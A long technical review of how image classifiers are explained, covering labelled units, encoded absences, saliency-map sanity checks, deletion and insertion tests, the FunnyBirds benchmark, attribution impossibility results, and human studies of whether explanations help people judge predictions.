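In the ski-resort example, the "bed" unit had a slight activation of 0.5. Lowering it to 0 raises the "ski resort" score from 3.5 to 3.8 and reduces the "bedroom" score from 0.3 to −0.3. The absence of a bed thus widens the margin from 3.2 to 4.1, but "bed" no longer appears in the explanation. Comparing the two classes doesn't restore it, since the difference between the unit's two weights is also multiplied by zero.

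One remedy is to use each unit's average activation as the baseline. With the average of 1.5 assumed earlier, the inactive "bed" unit contributes −0.6 × (0 − 1.5) = +0.9 to "ski resort". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, require that a "missing" feature get no credit, but they mean one set to its baseline value. An inactive unit is below its average, so it can still get credit.

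*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses each concept's average activation as the baseline, in a classifier whose last step is a weighted sum of named concepts. It lists concepts with below-average activations as "NOT". For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, but the lack of "a rosy breast" also raised the score. The list stays short because each class has only 25 to 35 nonzero weights. In an ordinary layer with 2,048 units, the same baseline would probably add hundreds of small entries for things nobody expected to see in the photograph.

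### Evidence against a class and evidence from absence

Doctors often reason from absent symptoms. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, which suggests flu rather than pneumonia. The missing symptoms are *pertinent negatives*, meaning that their absence supports the diagnosis. A symptom that the patient has and that counts against flu is not a pertinent negative. Similarly, the same negative weight can make a visible bed count against "ski resort" in one photograph and the absence of a bed count for it in another. Interpretable Basis Decomposition can't express either effect directly because its weights are positive.

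Dhurandhar and colleagues find pertinent negatives by searching for the smallest addition to an image that changes the predicted class. For a handwritten 3, the search found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. This limits the absent things an explanation should mention to those that would lead to a nearby class.

The method works on handwritten digits because black pixels in those images mark empty space. In a colour photograph, black pixels may be part of a cat. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) therefore defines an addition in terms of concepts instead of pixel brightness.

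Canizales and colleagues account for absence by giving each concept in the classifier's internal representation a positive or negative activation. They first subtract the average from the representations, so a negative activation means roughly that the image has less of the concept than usual. For some ship photographs, the prediction changed when they erased both "bay", which had a positive activation, and "countryside", which had a negative one.

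### Encoded absence

An absence can also take effect earlier in the network and change how active a unit is. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an *encoded absence*. Let $C=1$ if an image $x$ contains some concept and $C=0$ if it doesn't, with the rest of the image unchanged. Unit $j$ encodes the absence of the concept in this image if

$$f_j([x,\,C=1])<f_j([x,\,C=0]),$$

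where $f_j$ is the unit's activation. In other words, adding the concept makes the unit less active.

A network can use two connections to build a unit that activates when a concept is absent. A negative connection comes from a unit that detects the concept, and a positive connection supplies the activation that the concept can suppress. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant.

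Suppose a unit subtracts the activation of a "spaniel snout" unit from that of a "red coat" unit and replaces negative results with zero. Its weight for the class "Irish setter" is 0.5.

| Photograph | Red coat | Spaniel snout | Coat minus snout | Unit's activation | Contribution to "Irish setter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reddish spaniel | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
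| Close-up of a spaniel | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The photographs that most strongly activate this unit show red coats, so its label will probably be "red coat". An explanation of the setter photograph will then credit 1.5 to the coat, although the same coat with a spaniel's snout contributes only 0.5. Tracing the activation back one layer doesn't reveal the effect of the missing snout, because the "spaniel snout" unit is inactive and again gets zero. The lawn has no spaniel snout either, but the unit is inactive there because there is no red coat.

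Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel, and it learned this construction by itself. Every image had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection from a unit that responded to red and blue and a negative one from a unit that responded to green. Integrated gradients for this output highlighted the red and blue pixels, which are equally common in both classes.

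### Pasting patches into photographs

To look for encoded absences in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most activate each unit in the last convolutional layer. They also found the eight 48-by-48-pixel patches that activate the unit least. They then pasted one of these patches into a random corner of each photograph and recorded the unit's activation, averaged over positions:

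| Inserted patch | Mean activation, VGG19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches reduced activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. Covering a corner and creating unnatural edges therefore explain only a small part of the reduction. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50.

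Nearly every unit passed, which is less surprising than it sounds. The definition counts any set of patterns with a common effect as a concept, and a unit with negative incoming weights will almost always have some patch that lowers its activation. The size of the effect is more informative, and so is whether the patches share something recognisable. For example, a unit that helps the network recognise Border collies was least active on patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. But Hesse and colleagues picked three of the eight patches by hand for such displays, and the full sets they show mix several concepts.

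These measurements were also taken before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the average can be negative. With a larger patch, it fell to −0.38 in VGG19. The activations pooled for the class score can't be negative at any position, so a strongly negative corner can't cancel activity elsewhere, and the effect on the score is probably smaller.

Hesse and colleagues tested the effect on predictions separately. For each photograph that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they chose the unit that mattered most and pasted in the eight patches that activate it least. This changed 84% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a pasted patch can also add evidence for another class, as a patch showing a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When they prevented every unit from rising above its original activation, only 8.2% of the predictions changed, compared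 with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore has an effect, but most of the 84% came from what the patches added. Suppressing several important units instead of one might have a larger effect.

### Why "NOT" labels didn't predict suppression

Some unit labels already contain "not". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single concepts to formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single concepts, adds one more at each step and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, formulas with up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection labeled one unit "bullring", but the unit's longer formula covers many kinds of sports field and ends with "NOT football field" and "NOT railing".

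The label "NOT football field" does not seem to mean that football fields suppress the unit. If they did, pasting one into a photograph should lower the unit's activation. Hesse and colleagues tested this on the units in VGG19 and ResNet-50 for which the search found a NOT label. In VGG19, the mean activation was 2.51 with the named concept pasted in and 2.53 with a random patch. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with either.

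IoU measures only where masks overlap. Suppose the masks for "water" cover 1,000 pixels, 400 of them blue, and a unit's mask covers 500 of the 600 that aren't blue. The IoU is 500/1,000 = 0.5 for "water" and 500/600 = 0.83 for "water AND NOT blue". The longer label scores higher whether blue suppresses the unit or the unit detects muddy water and blue has no effect on it.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that "AND NOT" only removes the pixels that two masks share, so it changes nothing if they share none. They also developed a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. When concepts overlapped, it improved on 10 to 40% of the earlier formulas, but a higher IoU is not better evidence of suppression.

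Some NOT labels may still describe real suppression. One unit that supports the class "swimming hole" has a label close to "water AND NOT blue". When Mu and Andreas recoloured the water in a photograph blue, several networks predicted "grotto" instead. But recolouring also removes the original colour, so this doesn't show which change mattered. The blue patch in the corner test leaves the river unchanged, so that test could miss a unit that blue suppresses only where there is also water. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as proof of cause.

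### Two ways to find encoded absences

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to existing methods. The first, *non-target attribution*, explains the score of one class on photographs of other classes. To find out which absences support "Irish setter", we can run the photograph of the reddish spaniel through the network and explain its score for "Irish setter". The snout is present in this photograph, and it contributes −2 × 0.5 = −1 to the score.

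The second change is to search for inputs that *minimise* a unit's activation, either by generating an artificial image or by collecting real patches, as in the corner test. The search must use the unit's values before the network sets negative ones to zero. Otherwise, the close-up of the spaniel (−3) would have the same value as the empty lawn (0).

Both methods describe a unit or a class in general. To claim that a missing snout mattered for one photograph of a setter, we should add a snout to that photograph and check that the score falls. Hesse and colleagues did this kind of check on their tiny network, where adding a green pixel lowered the output for "no green pixel" from 0.22 to −0.11. The check is harder with natural photographs, because anything we insert also covers something else. Negative attributions can also be noise, so they don't prove by themselves that the network encodes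 an absence.

Explaining every class on photographs of all the others also takes too much computation to be practical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. As a shortcut, the researchers found each unit's ten least activating patches and computed attributions only for the photographs that contained them. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random photographs, so the shortcut finds some of the suppression.

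They also assume that concepts correspond to single units. If a concept is spread over several units, the definition still works if we replace the unit's activation with the activation along a direction, but someone has to find the right direction first.

### The skin-lesion test

If we overlook what is absent from an image, a classifier can remain biased after a correction that appears successful. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes a well-known collection of skin-lesion photographs in which about half of the non-cancerous images contain a colourful patch. A network can learn to recognise the patch instead of the lesion.

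Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained one network normally. For a second network, they added a penalty whenever the patch contributed to the "benign" score of a benign image, which is an established way to remove reliance on the *presence* of a feature. For a third, they also penalised the patch's contribution to the "malignant" score of the same images. This was meant to stop the network from treating the *absence* of a patch as a sign of cancer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes, where guessing would give 0.50:

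| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training | Patches on malignant images instead | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Presence penalty | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Presence and absence penalties | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The second network shows why the presence penalty isn't enough. A network that can't use the patch to raise the "benign" score can still use it to lower the "malignant" score, which favours the same diagnosis. Revealing this would take comparing the two classes on a benign image, rather than just explaining the "benign" score.

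On images without patches, the third network was as accurate as one trained on unbiased images (0.81). However, the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalties using unbiased data, which may not be available in practice. The correction was also incomplete, because the third network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one.

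## What do labelled units show that a saliency map does not?

Suppose that the ski-resort photograph from the earlier example shows a slope, a forest and a cabin. For a network that ends in pooling and a weighted sum, the contributions to "ski resort" might be spread over the picture like this:

| Unit | Slope | Forest | Cabin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| tree | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
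| bed | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (no label) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **2.1** | **0.9** | **0.5** | **3.5** |

A CAM heatmap displays the bottom row, and a unit explanation lists the last column. The heatmap shows that the slope mattered most. The unit explanation identifies the snow, and the unit's activation map shows roughly where the snow is.

The heatmap does better at the cabin, where it correctly shows that something supports "ski resort". A list of named units would leave out the 0.8 from the unlabelled unit and show only a little snow and some weak evidence for a bed there.

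### The case for each

Saliency maps don't use a vocabulary, so they can't mislabel evidence, and they include evidence that has no name. This is a serious advantage when the named concepts cover only a third of the score, as they did on average for the ResNet-50 explained with Interpretable Basis Decomposition. For the X-ray network that relies on one hospital's markings, a heatmap concentrated on the corner of the image would expose the problem immediately, while a unit explanation might list "lung opacity" and hide it.

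However, someone still has to interpret the highlighted region. *CE-FAM* notes that users find it hard to tell from a heatmap whether a pattern or a shape was critical. They may wrongly assume that the network used whatever they would have used themselves.

Achtibat and colleagues give an example in which knowing the region a network relied on explains very little about its prediction. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs relied on the area around the eyes for three faces. According to the units involved, it had detected large irises and round eyes in the face it estimated at 3–7 years, visible whites of the eyes and prominent eyebrows in the one at 25–32, and heavy wrinkles in the one above 60. Concepts can also overlap within one photograph. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps user-chosen concepts, notes that two concepts in the same place can contribute very differently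 to the prediction.

Two networks can likewise rely on the same region for different reasons. For example, one ski-resort classifier might have a unit for snow and another a unit for bright white areas. If both units contribute 2.4 on the slope, the heatmaps are identical, although only the second network would mistake white sand for a ski resort. Correct labels would reveal the difference. But if Network Dissection labels both units "snow", the unit explanations are also identical, and the second network's explanation is wrong, whereas its heatmap is only incomplete.

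### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

The original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues uses the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to each pixel, $\partial S_c/\partial x_{ij}$. One backward pass gives the whole map at the resolution of the image, but the map often looks grainy. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives *gradient times input*. *Guided backpropagation* produces much cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass to discard negative gradients at each step where the network sets negative activations to zero.

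Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each unit's activation map $f_k$, uses the result as the unit's weight and adds up the maps:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)},\qquad L^c(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,f_k(i,j)\Big).$$

If only pooling and a weighted sum follow the convolutional layer, the Grad-CAM heatmap is the same as the CAM heatmap, apart from its scale and the removal of negative values. Grad-CAM uses the same units as a unit explanation, but combines their activation maps into one heatmap without labelling the units.

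### Which maps depend on the network?

A saliency map can look convincing even if it depends little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, block by block from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps at each of the 17 steps. In the other, they trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both cases.

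Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two failed methods stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as weights were randomised. Multiplying by the pixel values copies the image's structure into the map, whatever the gradient is. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found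 the same effect, and that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

Whether even Grad-CAM passes depends on how the maps are compared. Adebayo and colleagues measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and found that Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Later work weakened several of these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determines the correct answer. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both passed, so guided backpropagation's earlier failure was partly due to the choice of task. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made the classes compete by using the gradients of all class scores to remove irrelevant pixels. With this change, gradient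 times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most thorough criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score on these checks, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps do well on these checks. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions each map marked as most important and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradient maps.

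They also showed that randomising weights can change a network's output less than one would expect. When they randomised one of the last convolutional layers in a ResNet-34, the class scores remained closely correlated with the original ones. ResNets have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, so most of the information bypassed the random weights. A faithful map should hardly change in this case. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the network's weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

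Papers from 2026 follow this advice unevenly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the weight test but no longer reports SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism but still describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as the "best". *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the similarity measure. After randomisation, the map built into its vision transformer appears to clearly fail the test if judged by its cosine similarity with the original map (0.963), but to pass if judged by the overlap between their top tenth of patches (0.109, with about 0.10 expected by chance).

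What has held up is the warning about appearances: a map that highlights a bird's outline may owe the outline to the photograph.

### Randomising the network under a unit explanation

We can apply the same test to a list of labelled units. If we randomise only the final layer, every activation map, pooled activation, label and highlighted region stays the same, because none of them depends on that layer's weights.

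Random weights change only the ranking of the units. Suppose the weights for "ski resort" are now −0.2 for "snow", 0.4 for "tree", 0.9 for "bed" and −0.1 for the unlabelled unit. With the same activations as before (3, 2, 0.5 and 4), the list begins with "tree" (0.8) and "bed" (0.45). The region for "tree" still covers the forest accurately, and nothing in the display shows that the ranking is meaningless. Accurate maps and labels are therefore no evidence that the right units are at the top. A CAM heatmap would at least change, because it depends on the weights.

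The ranking may also change less than it should if we ignore the signs. Binder and colleagues proved that strongly activated units are likely to make larger contributions than weakly activated ones even when the weights above them are random. In our example, the unlabelled unit is eight times as active as the "bed" unit. If we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, the "bed" unit makes the larger absolute contribution only about 8% of the time. WWW, the method of Ahn and colleagues, ranks units by absolute contribution, so part of its ranking would probably stay the same with random weights.

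With the signs included, random weights are as likely to reverse a ranking as to reproduce it, so the average correlation with the original ranking is zero. Comparing a list of contributions with a list of the most active units is therefore useful. If the two are nearly the same, the list of contributions gives little information about how the network used those units.

Randomising deeper layers changes the units, so an explanation that kept the old labels would be false, and we would have to label the units again.

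### Where a unit is active and what made it active

The pixels that activate a unit can lie well outside the region that its activation map highlights, like the headboard behind the pillow in the earlier example. The pixels that can affect a position are its *receptive field*. We can work out its size for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 3-by-3 filters and halves the map four times on the way. The first two convolutional layers widen the field by 2 pixels each, and after each halving, every further layer widens it by twice as much as before. Including the pooling steps, the total is

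$$1+(4+1)+(8+2)+(24+4)+(48+8)+96=196.$$

Each position in the 14-by-14 map can therefore depend on a 196-by-196-pixel area of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. Pixels near the centre of this area usually have more influence than those at its edge because they are connected to the position by more paths through the network.

CAM and Grad-CAM have the same weakness because they add up the same maps. Gradient maps and Concept Relevance Propagation avoid it by tracing the score back to the pixels, but their results depend on the rules used to trace it.

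*CE-FAM* measured how well the maps match the regions people would outline. It counted a hit when a concept's map scored more than halfway between a random map and a perfect one. For a ResNet-50 and the concepts in Broden, the maps of single units chosen by CLIP-Dissect scored a hit in 20% of cases, and those chosen by WWW in 11%. *CE-FAM*'s own maps, which combine many units, reached 25%. Single units did better than combined maps on colours (27% for CLIP-Dissect against 11%) but worse on objects (22% against 44%).

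These figures use the best of four candidate maps for each concept. With only the top candidate, they fall to 10%, 5% and 15%. *Less is More* (2024), which compares explanations of bird photographs with features outlined by experts, notes the same advantage for a method that can produce 300 maps per image. A poor match isn't always an error, since a network may recognise a bed by its headboard alone. But a reader who sees "bed" next to a highlighted region will probably assume the region shows what the network recognised as a bed.

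### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests can be applied to the pixels of a saliency map as well as to concepts and features. Researchers plot the class probability as they remove or add pixels in order of importance, then measure the area under the curve. A better map gives a smaller area for deletion and a larger one for insertion.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, used both tests to compare concept explanations with saliency maps. Their method takes visual attributes of each class from a language model, such as "yellow beak", finds them in photographs with a segmentation model and computes a direction for each one. For a new photograph, it combines each concept's map with an LRP heatmap. It then weights the result by the share of the class probability that disappears when the concept's region is blacked out, and adds up all the concepts. These were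 the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with areas in percent:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.1 | 11.5 |
| RISE | 54.0 | 13.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.0 | 9.5 |
| *ConEx* | 59.1 | 8.5 |

RISE finds important regions by covering random parts of the image, and iterated integrated attributions extends integrated gradients to the network's inner layers. *ConEx* did best, though only slightly better than the strongest saliency method. It also had an advantage in the deletion test because it sets its weights in nearly the same way, by deleting regions and measuring the drop in probability.

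The tests score only the combined map, so swapping the names "yellow beak" and "black wing" would not change any number in the table. The results show that concepts can help produce a good saliency map, but not that the labels are right.

### Birds with removable parts

Deletion tests also share a weakness of ablation, since a photograph with many missing pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by using computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The researchers can generate the same picture without one of these parts, and they included such incomplete birds in the training images, so the drop in the class score when a part is missing shows how much that part mattered.

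The evaluation scores explanations in three ways. *Completeness* measures whether an explanation marks the parts the prediction needs and leaves out the rest. *Correctness* is the rank correlation between the importance the explanation gives each part and the actual drop in score, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. *Contrastivity* measures whether explanations for two other species highlight the parts the bird shares with each of them. Guessing would give a contrastivity of 0.5.

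| Explanation | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| *ConEx* | ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Built-in heatmap | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Prototype patches | ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The *ConEx* scores come from Elisha and colleagues, who got somewhat different results for Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 (0.70, 0.56 and 0.68), so the comparison is approximate. *ConEx* beat the five saliency methods they tested, but they didn't include integrated gradients, which had scored higher on completeness and contrastivity in the original study. They also gave *ConEx* the five bird parts as its concepts, so it didn't have to discover the concepts used for scoring.

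Correctness is low for every method on the ResNet-50. Even *ConEx*'s score of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28. The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of method, since Grad-CAM's correctness rises from 0.55 on the ResNet-50 to 0.75 on the VGG-16.

BagNet did best overall. It classifies small patches and adds up the results. Its receptive field is only 33 by 33 pixels, so its heatmap can't be far from the pixels responsible. ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by matching patches of the photograph to patches from training images, did worst. The parts it rated most important tended to matter least. Of 1,000 patches that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth examined, 263 didn't touch any part of the bird, and only 510 matched a patch showing the same kind of part. A large receptive field could produce such errors, but ProtoPNet may also have matched the background.

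None of these explanations is a list of labelled units, but the benchmark would work well for testing one. We could add up the contributions of all units labelled "beak" and compare the total with the drop in score when the beak is missing. Wrong labels would worsen the list's result, which they don't do in a deletion test.

### Do the impossibility results apply to units?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some contribution scores can't reliably show whether the output will rise or fall if a feature increases a little. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated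 gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

Suppose the score depends on one feature with a value of 3 and a baseline of 0. In one model, the score is 0.8 times the feature, so it rises steadily to 2.4. In another, the score climbs to 4 when the feature reaches 2, then falls to 2.4 at 3. Completeness requires a contribution of 2.4 in both models, but a slight increase in the feature raises the score in the first and lowers it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours, provided the models can be flexible enough. In the worst case, a rule that uses only the contribution to tell the two behaviours apart therefore does no better than guessing, because its rates of correct answers for the two add up to at most 100%.

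The theorem doesn't prove that the methods fail on networks people train, so the researchers tested that separately. On three image collections, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the contributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients and two other methods that the theorem doesn't cover. They tested only single pixels, so the experiment doesn't show that whole regions of a saliency map are equally uninformative.

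The theorem doesn't apply to $w_n x_n$ in a network where only a weighted sum follows the units, because linear models aren't flexible enough for the construction. If the "snow" unit has an activation of 3 and contributes 2.4, its weight must be 0.8, and we know exactly how any change in its activation would affect the sum. We can't work out the weight of an inactive unit this way, because its contribution is zero whatever its weight.

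The order of similar units can still be arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Near-duplicate units are strongly correlated, so the order of two "snow" units probably means little. This is another reason to add up the contributions of units that share a label.

If further layers follow the units, as in VGG-16, the result of Bilodeau and colleagues probably applies to integrated gradients and Shapley values, because their proof treats features as numbers that enter a function, and these can be activations as well as pixels. They recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature instead. This takes a lot of computation for pixels. In their example with ten pixels, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a small effect with over 90% reliability.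 An explanation has only a few units, so we can try twenty activations for each and run only the layers above.

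## Do these explanations help people judge a prediction?

The tests described so far check how accurately an explanation describes the network. Someone who has to act on a prediction mainly wants to know whether it is right. Even an accurate explanation may not help much with that, because the reader still has to judge whether the network's reasons are good.

### Diagnosing errors

When Zhou and colleagues proposed the ranked list of units, they also used it to explain mistakes. Their classifier labeled a photograph of gardening as "cutting vegetables". The second unit on the list was one for tables, and its highlighted region lay on the ground, so they concluded that the unit had wrongly detected a table there. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have subtracted the table unit's contribution from both class scores, since each score is just a weighted sum of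 the units' activations. The diagnosis is right if "gardening" then scores higher than "cutting vegetables"; otherwise, the table unit was at most part of the problem.

The same doubt applies to the explanation that attributes the VGG-16's correct prediction of a crosswalk to "airplane". Another explanation attributes its prediction of a market to "sofa", while a ResNet-18 relied on more relevant concepts for the same photographs. In their paper on Interpretable Basis Decomposition, Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the VGG-16 may sometimes be right for the wrong reasons. However, the "airplane" direction might also respond to something that belongs on a street, in which case the network may have a good reason for its prediction despite the wrong label. Nobody tested this by removing the direction or editing the photograph.

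Another example is easier to believe. Both networks misclassified a recreation room in which playing cards covered a table. The ResNet-18 predicted an art school, with "hand", "paper" and "drawing" as its main concepts, and the VGG-16 predicted a cafeteria, with "table", "chair" and "map". A person looking at the photograph can see how the cards might be mistaken for drawings or maps.

Bau and colleagues used units to study an adversarial attack, a change to an image that people can't see but that makes a network misclassify it. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so that their VGG-16 predicted a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the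 original class and to the attack's target class.

We should partly expect this pattern, since an attack has to change the class scores and these units affect them most. Bau and colleagues had used ablation to show that the units matter for whole classes, but on the attacked images they only recorded activations. A direct test would reset the bedroom units to their original values and check whether the prediction returns to "ski resort". Even without that test, the unit explanation should help a reader here, because "bed" and "sofa" are obviously bad reasons for a prediction about a picture of a snowy slope.

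Only *CE-FAM* tested its diagnosis by intervention. When the yellow patches in the photograph of the misclassified indigo bunting were masked, the network classified it correctly. This shows that the error came from those patches, but not necessarily from their colour, because the masks also hid everything else in them. Such tests are worth doing, since the watermark that Achtibat and colleagues found in the photograph of a safe turned out not to be decisive.

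Also, researchers selected all of these examples for a paper and knew the right answer when they read the explanation, whereas a user usually doesn't know it.

### Which explanation looks more reasonable?

Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition with those from labelled units, CAM and Grad-CAM. Each worker saw a photograph and a prediction with two different explanations, one from "Robot A" and one from "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had at most four heatmaps, each showing the strongest 20% of its pixels, with a concept name where the method provided one. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 evaluations. On average, workers preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition to each alternative for all four networks.

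According to the paper's abstract, the method produces "more faithful and interpretable explanations". The ratings can't support the word "faithful", because the workers didn't know what the network had computed and could only judge whether an explanation was plausible. One worker preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition for a photograph of a locker room because the list of labelled units had "features that are not attributes of a locker room". But if the network did use those features, the worker marked the list down for being accurate. By the same standard, a method would score better if it left "airplane" out of the crosswalk explanation, although a user looking for flaws in the network needs to see it.

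A second experiment made better use of the workers' sense of what is reasonable. Both robots used the same kind of explanation, but they were different networks that had made the same prediction. One was always a ResNet-50, and the other was an AlexNet, a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 or a mirrored copy of the ResNet-50. With Interpretable Basis Decomposition, workers tended to find the ResNet-50 more reasonable than the three weaker networks, and they mostly rated it, correctly, as equal to its mirrored copy. The method did better than CAM but only about as well as Grad-CAM, or marginally better.

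This design counts an unreasonable explanation against the network rather than the explanation method, so it doesn't penalize a method for accurately showing a network's flaws. It also controls for the workers' possible preference for explanations with more pictures. But it tests whether people can pick the better of two networks, which is easier than judging a single prediction from one network.

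### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this harder problem in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. It covered two kinds of heatmap (Grad-CAM and BagNet) and two prototype methods (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its comparisons with training patches in a decision tree). The results show difficulties that any explanation has to overcome, although none of these methods produces a list of labelled units.

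In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The photographs showed birds, and the researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

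| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class picked, network correct | Right class picked, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed most predictions, whether or not they were right. Suppose half of a network's predictions are wrong, and we keep only those a participant believed after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap. About 52% of the predictions we keep would be right, barely above the original 50%.

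For photographs that the network had misclassified, participants picked the right class from the Grad-CAM heatmaps about as often as by guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked which class the network had predicted, 53.6% of the answers were correct. The heatmaps gave participants some information about the network's prediction, but didn't show them that it was wrong. Faithful explanations in general have this problem, because when a network finds strong evidence for the wrong class, a faithful explanation will show that evidence.

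BagNet's results also show that explanations that do well in automatic tests can still be hard for people to use. Its heatmaps did best in the *FunnyBirds* evaluation, but when the network was correct, participants used them much less successfully than Grad-CAM's. Participants identified BagNet's correct predictions only about half the time, though this should have been easy because BagNet always chooses the class with the most activated heatmap. Its heatmaps for the leading classes probably look too similar.

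Participants liked having explanations anyway. On average, they would have switched to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones.

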